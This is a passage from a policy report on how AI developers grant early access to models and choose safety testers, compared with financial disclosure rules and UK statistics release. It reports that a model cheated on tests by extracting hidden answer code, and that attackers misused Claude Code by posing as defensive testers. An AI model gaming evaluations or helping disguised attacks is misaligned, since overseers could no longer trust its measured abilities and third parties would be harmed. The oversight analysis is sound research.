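A country could match last year's best model for about a tenth of what the leader now spends. That figure excludes the salaries and expertise needed for a successful training run, and the cost would still grow 3.5-fold each year. Training such a model would also be poor value while anyone can download a good one that is less than a year behind the best.

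Running models is a more realistic goal. For tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, a government can buy computers to run open-weight or licensed models for its ministries, power grid and hospitals. Adapting an open model to a national language costs a few million. Testing models and training people to use them costs tens of millions a year. If Washington then cut off access to Claude, these services could keep working.

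Woodward and Rogoyski call a national model that trails the leaders "a floor, not parity". It can sort security logs, review code and help staff decide which patches to install first, but it may miss flaws that an attacker's better model finds. National projects also tend to rely on American suppliers. About 70% of the projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American.

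Countries may build expensive alternatives anyway. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system, and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe eventually paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. The June directive may have a similar effect on AI. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, called it "another wake-up call", and Kerry counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 national AI projects. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* that the sudden removal of American models from foreign use showed officials no longer cared about the strategy behind their own export programme. Emerson would have expected customers to look for another source,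 and each cutoff gives them a stronger reason to, although most of the national projects will take years to reduce anyone's dependence.

### How good a substitute open models are

Most companies excluded from early access can already use open-weight models instead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale to the public.

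The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October. The AI Security Institute found that two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

The British and American test of Kimi K3 in July illustrates such a gap. The testers gave models 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and measured how far each could get towards a working attack. Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome, running code of its choice, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole break-in once in ten attempts, against six or seven times for the strongest closed models. But the testers had switched off the closed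 models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. A security firm whose requests a public model keeps refusing could find the weaker open model more useful.

Whether a lag of some months matters for defence depends mainly on whether attackers have to wait too. Suppose that a defender gets a new tool *d* months after its launch and needs *p* months to fix the flaws it finds, and that attackers get an equal tool after *a* months. The defender is then exposed for

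$$E = \max(0,\; d + p - a) \text{ months.}$$

The table assumes that fixing the flaws takes three months and that an equal open model appears after six.

| Defender | Attackers wait for the open model (*a* = 6) | Attackers misuse the closed model (*a* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted at launch (*d* = 0) | 0 months | 1 month |
| Admitted two months later (*d* = 2) | 0 months | 3 months |
| Relies on the open model (*d* = 6) | 3 months | 7 months |

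In the middle column, admitting foreign organisations two months late, as Anthropic did in June, does no harm. Even organisations that are left out are exposed only until they fix their flaws, so hiring more engineers would help them as much as getting the model sooner. If attackers get the closed model early, every month of delay does harm. Attackers have already gained access to a less capable model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations by presenting the work as defensive testing. Anthropic's ban on Chinese users had not stopped the group.

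The calculations apply to software that the defender maintains itself. A company that mostly runs Windows and Linux depends more on when Microsoft and the Linux maintainers get the model. For much other work, such as translating documents or summarising medical records, an open model three months behind should be good enough. Such a model is less satisfactory for a European security vendor whose American competitor has Mythos, since customers can compare their products today. It is no use to the British institute, which needs to examine the specific model a developer is about to release.

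Governments could also cut off access to open-weight models, which excluded firms can use as a substitute. In July, the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. A group representing 179 start-up founders and companies wrote to the administration to defend access to them, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint statement in favour of open models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Both companies have real security concerns about models whose safeguards anyone can remove, but they would also gain leverage over excluded firms if the main alternative became harder to get.

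China could stop publishing its best models too. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to keep their own lawful copies of open models, along with the machines to run them. Nobody abroad can switch off a saved copy, but it falls further behind the frontier every month.

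## Safety testers chosen by the developers they test

When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, the institute had no legal right to them. Private testers have no such right either, although the public relies on them for much of its outside evidence about dangerous models. The developer decides who tests a model, when they start, how long they have, which version they use and often what they may publish. A bank might return the favor of early access by signing a contract, but a tester could only do so by softening its report, which would harm everyone who relies on it.

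### What testers cannot get elsewhere

Anyone can test a model that is sold to the public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past evaluations, including tests METR ran in early 2025 on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without the company's involvement. But such tests come after release and usually cover the model with its safeguards on, so refusals hide what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards.

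Testers also want to read a model's raw reasoning, the text it writes before answering, and to learn how it has behaved inside the company. OpenAI gave METR both kinds of information for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) found that the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. It estimated that the model could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, or more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. A tester that missed the cheating would have badly misjudged the model's abilities.

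Short tests also tend to make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. In April 2025 METR reported that it had tested OpenAI's o3 "in a relatively short time" and with simple supporting software, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. METR expected that more effort would have drawn better performance from the model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant safety testers access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. METR, unusually, publishes many of its terms, so most of what outsiders know about these arrangements is about METR.

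| METR's arrangement | Length | What METR received | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Not published | The model with and without safeguards, raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March 2026 | One-month assessment window | The companies' best internal models, raw reasoning, other private information | No approval of the report, but each company could redact its own information |
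| Anthropic's use of AI in research, August to October 2026 | About 11 weeks | Internal data, a private risk report, staff interviews | Anthropic could redact private information |

OpenAI had also held the right to approve METR's report on GPT-5 in 2025, and METR noted then that no other report on its website had needed a company's approval. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

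In the four-company pilot, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication but did not need their approval. But METR had let any company withdraw silently until it approved the use of its private information, so outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left.

Anthropic changed its terms for outside evaluators in autumn 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review, though Anthropic neither vetoed it nor redacted anything. On 13 October, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over evaluators' publications. Two days later, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in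 *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

The new terms give six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic gave up its veto but can still demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Bad publicity may have hastened the change, but Anthropic had already promised in September to strengthen outside assessment.

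### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic asked METR to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with its researchers. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

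In its answer, published on 5 November, METR said Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was very uncertain, and the team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

Readers could not check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider right than the one in its October announcement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on them, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing the redacted information.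 According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions for the same reason, while accepting that they made METR's work harder to check. The reason is plausible, since a company that has found a quicker way to improve its models would not want competitors to copy it. But Anthropic could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and METR is the only outsider that has seen enough to tell the difference.

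METR contradicted Anthropic despite the redactions. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. In the private version of that report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. METR needed private access to compare the public and private claims, and nobody else could have made that comparison.

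### Whether selection discourages criticism

The argument that developers' control over access discourages criticism predates these arrangements. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues wrote mainly about people who test public models through ordinary accounts. A researcher who wants to know whether a model will help with a crime has to ask it to, which usually breaks the developer's terms of service. The developer can then close the account or sue. Longpre and colleagues argued that fear of being banned or sued keeps some researchers from running such tests or publishing the results. They also thought developers' own researcher access programmes were a poor substitute because the programmes reach too few people and are not independent of the company's interests.

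"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI developers make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows rules on responsible disclosure. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend accounts for such research, and to let researchers appeal if their accounts are suspended. Developers could let universities or non-profits decide who qualifies, to limit favouritism.

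Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They proposed standard forms for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes modelled on bug bounties, and a centre that would pass each report to every developer affected, since a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. Researchers could use such a system without having a good relationship with the developer. But neither paper's proposals would by themselves give anyone access to a model before release, when the developer's control is greatest.

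At least one critic has lost an ordinary account. In January 2024 the artist Reid Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published evidence in IEEE Spectrum that the image generator Midjourney reproduced film stills. Midjourney had banned Southen while he was investigating, and banned him again when he opened another account. He had no special access, but a technical safe harbour is meant to prevent bans like his.

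No invited safety tester is publicly known to have lost access because of a critical report. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. But METR had agreed that the risk was very low, and dropping the best-known tester in the field would have attracted attention. A small group with no reputation might fare worse after a similar review.

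A dispute that became public in early December 2026 may provide a better test. In November, OpenAI had picked four organisations to work inside the company, including Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive or work against their developers. Six Apollo researchers were to spend four months there. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, then complained that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was punishing Apollo for an earlier finding. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a concern that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching any definite conclusion. That would also spare OpenAI an unwelcome one. That Apollo complained publicly is some evidence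 against general self-censorship. OpenAI's decision on whether to invite Apollo back will be worth watching.

### Why self-censorship is hard to see

The most direct evidence of restraint comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which explains that METR's work depends on good relationships with the companies and that this influenced the pilot. METR objected to relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It listed these omissions among the effects of its need to keep the companies cooperative. Any careful author drops weak claims, but METR was presumably less quick to drop ones that flattered the companies.

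Without that admission nobody outside would have known, because readers can't tell that a sentence was left out. Lost access can be nearly as hard to detect. A displeased developer can leave a tester out of the next release, allow it one week instead of three, or answer its questions slowly, and blame the schedule each time. When METR works on an unreleased model, only the researchers involved know which developer it is working with, and they use code names (METR, 2026). This protects the developer's secrets, but it also keeps outsiders from noticing when an engagement stops.

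Commenters on *Model access for third-parties* asked whether METR could complain publicly if a developer refused it a version it needed. A METR researcher guessed that it would usually complain to the developer first and disclose the problem in the evaluation report, and that it would go to the government if the missing access left an imminent catastrophe possible. The researcher also described METR as not very adversarial day to day, saying it has options it doesn't use and could have others it doesn't request. METR needs the developer in order to write its report. In Emerson's terms, it has little power over the developer, because the developer can release its model without that report.

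Some invented numbers show why even suspected restraint matters. Suppose that one model in five has a serious problem and that a tester always finds it, but keeps quiet about it with probability *s*. After a clean report, the chance that the model has the problem anyway is

$$\frac{0.2s}{0.2s + 0.8}.$$

A clean report brings the risk to zero if the tester never keeps quiet about a problem, but leaves it at 11% if the tester keeps quiet half the time. A reader who doesn't know how often the tester keeps quiet can't tell which figure applies, even if no developer has ever punished a tester.

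In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that others can judge them. She says this would make it much harder for developers to get away with choosing overly friendly evaluators, and would let outside scientists disagree with an evaluator who is competent but mistaken. But her remedy depends heavily on the developer. In METR's November assessment, for example, Anthropic controlled the evidence that readers needed.

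### Developers' reasons for choosing testers

Security is the developers' strongest reason for choosing their own testers. A model without safeguards is valuable to criminals, and testers are small organisations. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May other attackers systematically probed its systems. METR believes neither group got sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security (METR 2026). A developer would be irresponsible to give a model without safeguards to every group that asked.

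Testers also see trade secrets, and METR considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for them. Without such checks, developers would probably share less. It is unclear how far the checks extend, but approving a whole report goes well beyond removing trade secrets from it. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that OpenAI defended cuts as protecting confidential information, while Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators.

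Developers also have reason to be selective about competence, because an inexperienced tester can mistake a model's refusal for inability, or fail to notice that the model recognises the test. Anthropic looks for this expertise and for independence, which excludes evaluators that hold its shares. Supervising testers also takes staff time away from other work. METR thanked employees at all four companies in its pilot for substantial effort.

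These reasons justify keeping the list of testers short and vetting them carefully. They are weaker reasons for letting the developer choose the testers alone, since another body could check a tester's security and skill. They don't justify letting the developer block conclusions that contain no secrets.

### Access by right in Europe

Anthropic has compared METR's role in its offices to that of the examiners regulators station inside large banks. But a bank can't send its examiners away, because their authority comes from law. The EU's AI Act creates something closer to bank examination for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

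Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to hand over the technical documentation it must keep under the act, and any other information needed to check whether it is complying. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of its request. Its AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer first. A panel of independent scientists can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work.

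Article 92 lets the AI Office conduct its own evaluation of the model after consulting a board of the member states. It can do so if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

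| | Voluntary testing | Testing under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tester | The developer | The Commission |
| Which version and for how long | By agreement | The Commission's request |
| If the developer refuses | No test | Possible fine |
| Main weakness | The tester needs another invitation | The Commission must decide to act |

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. No information request or evaluation under either article appears to have become public. The Commission need not announce information requests, so it may have made some privately. Developers may also cooperate more readily because they know the Commission could compel them.

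The powers have limits besides going unused. They belong to the Commission, so a private tester that a developer turns away can't invoke them. They also concern models on the EU market, so they probably don't cover a model that a developer uses only internally, or one it offers only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 in September. And the AI Office gets technical assistance from METR, so it relies for expertise partly on people who also need developers' goodwill.

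The act's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, covers private testers more directly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer looks for a qualified tester and can't find one. They also agree to give some independent evaluators free access after release, including to versions with the fewest safeguards, and to publish criteria for judging applications.

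The code contains a version of Longpre's safe harbour. Signatories promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find, provided that the evaluators act in good faith and follow disclosure rules. A developer can ordinarily delay publication by at most 30 business days. On paper, these evaluators have far better protection than METR had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

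The code does not define what access is appropriate or how many evaluators are enough, and the developer chooses the evaluators. A developer could give two friendly groups access for two weeks and argue that it had complied. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, has proposed access standards that would make these terms more specific.

### The case for giving outsiders the models used inside

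Most testers want access to a model so they can study it. *Model access for third-parties* argues that outside researchers should also be able to use the best internal models for their own work, much as developers' employees do. Its list of suitable outsiders is deliberately long. It includes testers, academics, forecasters, grant-makers and groups working on defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, but not the general public or competing developers.

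The post's main argument is that if AI does a growing share of research, the amount of safety work outsiders can do will depend increasingly on which models they can run. With equal access, philanthropists could buy billions of dollars' worth of AI labour for safety, which the post suggests might be worth more than a tenfold increase in outside staff. One commenter adds that most good safety researchers will probably be outside the leading company when their work matters most, because this group includes those at other developers.

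Ordinary access is already inadequate for some safety researchers. One commenter reported that cyber safeguards had been "a huge issue" for research on controlling AI systems, and another that Fable had blocked strategy research unrelated to hacking. Developers have since widened access for verified security researchers, but in the summer commenters knew of no equivalent programme for people studying AI research itself. Researchers who study models also want to retrain them and inspect their internal workings, which most commercial access does not allow.

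The security objection is stronger here than for a handful of testers, because many more people would have access. A commenter replied that the added risk should be small if there were one outsider with access for every five employees. That is reasonable if outsiders are as well protected as employees, but METR's near misses suggest that small groups would have to spend a good deal of money to reach that standard.

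Wider access could also make it harder to keep a problem quiet. In the example above, suppose five testers examine the same model and each independently keeps quiet about a problem half the time. The chance that all five keep quiet is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so five clean reports would leave a risk of under 1%, rather than 11%. But the testers would not really be independent, because all five would want access to the developer's next model.

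## Early access to company news and official statistics

American stock analysts once depended on the companies they assessed, much as safety testers do now. Until 2000, many listed companies told favoured analysts and large investors about their earnings before telling the public. British ministers and officials used to see official statistics a day before publication. About a dozen trading firms paid to receive the results of an American consumer survey two seconds early. Pressure from regulators, statisticians and the press ended or reduced all three practices. Because market prices respond quickly to news, researchers could estimate how much early access had been worth.

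### Regulation FD

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, adopted Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD) in August 2000. The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000) explains that investors who heard bad news late lost money to those who heard it early. Managers could also use news as "a commodity" to keep the favour of particular analysts. Analysts who wanted to keep getting early news had reason to write favourably about a company, and the SEC had reports of companies shutting critical analysts out of calls and meetings. AI developers have the same kind of leverage over applicants for early access. The SEC acted without knowing exactly how common selective disclosure was, because companies did it privately.

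If a listed company deliberately gives important unpublished information to an investment professional, or to a shareholder who is likely to trade on it, the rule requires the company to publish the information at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, the company generally has 24 hours to publish after a senior official finds out.

eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, the current text, makes an exception for people who owe the company a duty of trust, such as its lawyers and accountants, and for anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. These people may know the news early, but insider-trading law forbids them to trade on it. Ordinary conversations with customers and suppliers fall outside the rule, so a company can still show its best customers a new product first.

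Favoured analysts seem to have lost part of their advantage. CXO Advisory summarises a study of 3,000 analysts, in which those who had made the most accurate earnings forecasts before the rule did relatively worse after it. Some of that decline would have happened anyway, because the best forecasters in any period owe part of their record to luck. Better evidence is that working for a large research firm came to matter less for accuracy. Forecasts also became less accurate on average, as one would expect if companies had stopped giving analysts private information. The accounting researcher Shyam Sunder, quoted by Caley in *Savvy Financial Analysts Have Adapted to Regulation Fair Disclosure*, thinks analysts' views became more diverse and better reasoned once they no longer had to trade praise for information.

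*Regulation FD*, a review of the research by Koch, Lefanowicz and Robinson (2013), found that the rule reduced the total amount of information available about small and high-technology companies, although some companies published more and information about the average company did not get worse. Analysts also continued to get minor details from private meetings that they could combine into something valuable, which the rule allows.

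Enforcement has been weak. Only the SEC can bring a case under Regulation FD, and it must show that the company knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that the information was important and unpublished. By 2017 it had acted in thirteen cases, according to a summary carried by the Shareholder Forum (2017). It settled twelve for small penalties, usually paid by the companies, and lost the only one it took to court, against Siebel Systems in 2005. *Managers' Private Communications with Analysts* (Ali, Durney and colleagues, 2025) found that analysts' reports were more informative to investors after that defeat, which suggests some managers had gone back to giving private hints. Bengtzen (2017) reports that selected investors spend billions of dollars on private access to managers.

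### Official statistics in Britain

British rules were stricter on paper. *The Pre-release Access to Official Statistics Order 2008* let the person responsible for a statistic show it to ministers, senior officials and their advisers, normally no more than 24 hours before publication. The benefit to the public had to outweigh the damage to trust in the figures, and the number of recipients had to be as small as possible. Their job titles had to be listed publicly by the time the statistic came out. Before seeing a figure that could move markets, recipients signed a promise not to reveal it, hint at its direction, or use it for personal gain or political advantage. Breaking the promise could count against them in later decisions about early access.

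The number of people given early access still grew. *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading* (Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe, 2022) used freedom-of-information requests to find that 10 or 11 people saw the gross domestic product (GDP) figures early each year from 2006 to 2009, rising to 39 in 2011 and about 50 by 2015. Each addition may have seemed reasonable to the official who approved it.

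In March 2017 John Pullinger, then the head of Britain's statistical service, tried tighter controls on early access to Office for National Statistics (ONS) figures, giving fewer people access and for less time. By June he had decided that the controls were not working. He concluded in *Ending Pre-release Access to Official Statistics Produced by ONS* (Pullinger, 2017) that the damage to public trust outweighed the benefits, and stopped early access from 1 July other than in exceptional cases.

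### Prices before and after the change

The sudden end of early access let Kurov and colleagues test whether the figures had been leaking. They followed the price of futures contracts on the pound against the dollar from 2012 to 2019, around ten regular announcements about the British economy. For each one they measured the surprise,

$$S = \frac{A - E}{\sigma},$$

where *A* is the published figure, *E* is the median forecast of economists surveyed beforehand, and σ is the usual size of a surprise. If no trader knows the figure, the pound should not move in the direction of the surprise until publication.

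Six of the announcements moved the pound. Four came from the ONS, and officials saw these before publication until July 2017. The other two were private surveys of purchasing managers, which officials had not seen early. Before the change, the pound began moving ahead of three of the ONS figures: inflation, retail sales and industrial production. A typical surprise in retail sales shifted it by about 22 basis points (hundredths of 1%), about 10 of them before publication. Across the three figures, an average of 42% of the movement came before publication. This early movement began only about half an hour beforehand, although recipients had held the figures for up to a day. Someone trading on a leak has reason to wait, because other news then has less time to move the price against them and heavier trading hides their orders.

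After July 2017, the early movement fell by about 94% and the reaction at publication grew by 32%. A general rise in the market's sensitivity doesn't explain the change, because the market's reaction to the private surveys, which had shown no early movement, weakened over the same period. Kurov and colleagues also found no sign that the 2016 Brexit referendum had caused the change.

The study doesn't identify a leaker and acknowledges that it cannot settle where the informed trading came from. Traders might have forecast the figures better than the surveyed economists, for instance by using satellite images, but they would have had no reason to stop on the day ministers lost access. The 94% figure is less certain than it looks because it rests on only about 30 releases of each statistic after the change. It is also odd that the pound did not move before the GDP figures were released, since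 dozens of people had seen them in advance.

All the early trading took place under the 2008 order, with its signed promises and published lists. Kurov and colleagues call the currency market unregulated, unlike the markets in shares and government bond futures, where regulators would pursue insider trading. The promises not to profit probably deterred few people when nobody was checking the trades.

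The ONS publishes every exception it makes. These are often for the Bank of England, which may need inflation or employment figures just before it sets interest rates. The ONS log has three entries for 2018 and 2019 combined, and eight each for 2024 and 2025. One entry can cover several releases, so the count is rough, but exceptions seem to have become more common.

Other government departments never stopped giving early access to their statistics. Under a *Pre-release access list* (2026) published in August, the prime minister's office receives figures 24 hours early, and the recipients include four press and communications staff. The Royal Statistical Society (2026) complained the same month that, as a result, the public sees new figures together with a prepared press line.

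### The survey that traders could buy early

The University of Michigan's monthly survey of consumer confidence can move the American stock market. In 2007 the news company Thomson Reuters bought the exclusive right to distribute it for more than $1 million. About a dozen high-speed trading firms each paid the company over $6,000 a month to receive the result two seconds before its other clients, who got it at 9:55. Thomson Reuters stopped the early release in July 2013, under pressure from New York's attorney general.

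*Early peek advantage?* (Hu, Pan and Wang, 2017) studied trading in futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In the first second after the early release, traders exchanged 2,855 contracts on average, compared with 87 a second at quiet times. More than 85% of the price change in that second happened within the first 200 milliseconds. The price had finished adjusting by the time other investors saw the survey.

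Hu and colleagues compared this with a survey of service businesses that everyone received at the same moment.

| Price change after a typical surprise, 2009–2013 (basis points) | First second | Next four seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan survey, sold early | 8.26 | −0.44 (not significant) |
| Service-business survey, released to all at once | 8.45 | 3.07 |

After Thomson Reuters ended the early sale, the Michigan survey also began to move prices for several seconds, which suggests that the early sale had made the market adjust faster. Hu and colleagues argue that it even helped ordinary investors, because the fast firms traded mostly with one another and used up their advantage before anyone else had the news. With a simultaneous release, a fast firm can still trade for a few seconds against people who have not yet reacted.

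That argument assumes that ordinary investors knew about the early sale and stayed out of the market for those two seconds. Thomson Reuters advertised the sale to high-speed traders, but Hu and colleagues also write that it became public only through press reports in 2013. In *Tiered Information Disclosure* (2019), Wu, Liu and colleagues looked at individual shares and found that firms trading during the two seconds made substantial profits, which may have raised costs for others.

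Prices do not always adjust so fast. The SEC once sent company filings to a small group of investors before the public, apparently without meaning to favour them. Jackson, Jiang and Mitts found in *How Quickly Do Markets Learn?* that informed traders then took minutes to move the price, though a long filing is much harder to trade on than a single survey number.

The Michigan sale earned Thomson Reuters money but probably gave it little of the kind of leverage that worried the SEC. Before 2000, analysts gave companies friendly coverage in return for news, but the trading firms that bought from Thomson Reuters paid a monthly fee and had no need to praise it.

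### Where the comparison fails

The length of early access matters far more for an AI model than for a statistic. A company can benefit from a model throughout the early-access period, and may keep some of the customers it wins after that period ends. A statistic is worth almost nothing to a trader once everyone has it. In Britain, one hour of early access might have been worth nearly as much to a dishonest recipient as 24 hours, because the suspicious trading came in the last half hour before publication.

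Competition among recipients also helps excluded competitors less when the early access is to an AI model. When a dozen firms raced to trade on the Michigan survey, they quickly produced a correct price that everyone else could use. Software companies with early access to a coding model may produce better software for their customers, but that doesn't help a competitor without the model. The main exception is patches for shared software.

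Simultaneous release, the remedy for early access to both company news and official statistics, is easy and carries little risk when only information is released. A company can tell a million investors its earnings as easily as ten, and the figures are unlikely to help anyone break into a hospital's network. But releasing Mythos Preview to everyone at once would have given it to attackers too. The ONS's exceptions for the Bank of England are a closer parallel to Project Glasswing than its general ban on early access, because the Bank gets the figures early so that it can act for the public.

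The confidentiality exception in Regulation FD carries over least well to early model access. A lawyer can know a company's earnings early without profiting from them, but a partner that isn't allowed to benefit from a model has little reason to want it. The exception suits outside testers better, because they can do their job without using the model commercially. Regulation FD now applies to Anthropic, which became a listed company in November 2026. If Anthropic shows an investment bank an unreleased model that could affect Anthropic's share price, it must either tell the public or get the bank to promise confidentiality. The bank then can't legally trade Anthropic's shares on what it learns, but it can still use the model to get ahead of other banks, because the regulation protects Anthropic's investors rather than the bank's competitors.

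### What can transfer

Lists of recipients, time limits, duties and penalties can govern early access to AI models as well as to figures, and some current proposals would use them for AI.

| | Regulation FD | UK statistics under the 2008 order | Anthropic's access programme for Mythos since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of recipients | None | Job titles, published by the time of release | None known |
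| Limit on the lead | No lead, unless the recipient is bound to secrecy | 24 hours, with rare exceptions | None |
| Duties on recipients | Confidentiality and no trading | No leaks, personal gain or political advantage | Use on own systems, unless Anthropic approves more |
| Penalty | SEC action against the company | Possible loss of later access | Anthropic can withdraw access |

In Britain, publishing the job titles of people with early access did not stop their number from growing, which suggests that lists alone are not enough to limit access. But the lists did let critics see that press officers were among the recipients. If an AI developer listed the companies admitted to a preview, outsiders could likewise check whether they included its investors or large customers. They can do this for only eleven of Glasswing's first members.

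A time limit suits an ordinary business preview, where the developer plans to release the model anyway. For a model with dangerous hacking abilities, a set end date could arrive before defenders have fixed the flaws they found. The time limit for such a model would have to be a date for reviewing the restriction rather than ending it.

Duties can limit what recipients do with a model, even if they cannot stop recipients from benefiting. A security company could promise to use the model only on its own code, or not to pass its outputs to an affiliate. Breaches would be easier to detect than leaks of British statistics were, because a developer can usually record how each customer uses its model, but nobody else sees those records. Kurov and colleagues could look for leaks as outsiders because the price of the pound is public. Early access to a model leaves no comparable public trace.

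Who imposes the penalty therefore matters. Under Regulation FD, a separate agency, the SEC, punishes companies that disclose material information selectively, though it enforces the rule weakly. If a developer alone judges whether its partners have broken the rules, and punishes them by withdrawing the model, every new duty on partners gives them another reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

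## Proposals for making the choice accountable

No equivalent of the SEC polices how AI developers choose early-access partners, and few proposals address that choice directly. Most concern whether a model is safe to release or who can stop the release. The proposals can be compared by how far they would meet six requirements for accountability, each of which an outsider could check: that the developer publish its criteria, list its recipients, give reasons for refusals, step aside from decisions in which it has a financial interest, allow an appeal to someone independent, and set an end date for exclusivity.

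### What each requirement would change

Publishing the criteria for early access limits what applicants can usefully offer a developer. If the developer counts only an applicant's security controls and the number of people who rely on its software, a bank gains nothing by praising the developer to legislators. The developer has to set the criteria before it knows who has applied, because otherwise it can fit them to the firms it likes. Publishing them takes almost no time. Criminals can learn from the published criteria which documents to forge, so a developer would keep some of its fraud checks secret.

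Publishing a list of recipients would make a developer's favours much harder to hide, though it would not prevent them. It poses a greater security risk than the other proposals here, because thieves would learn whose systems to attack. Competing developers would also learn which customers to court.

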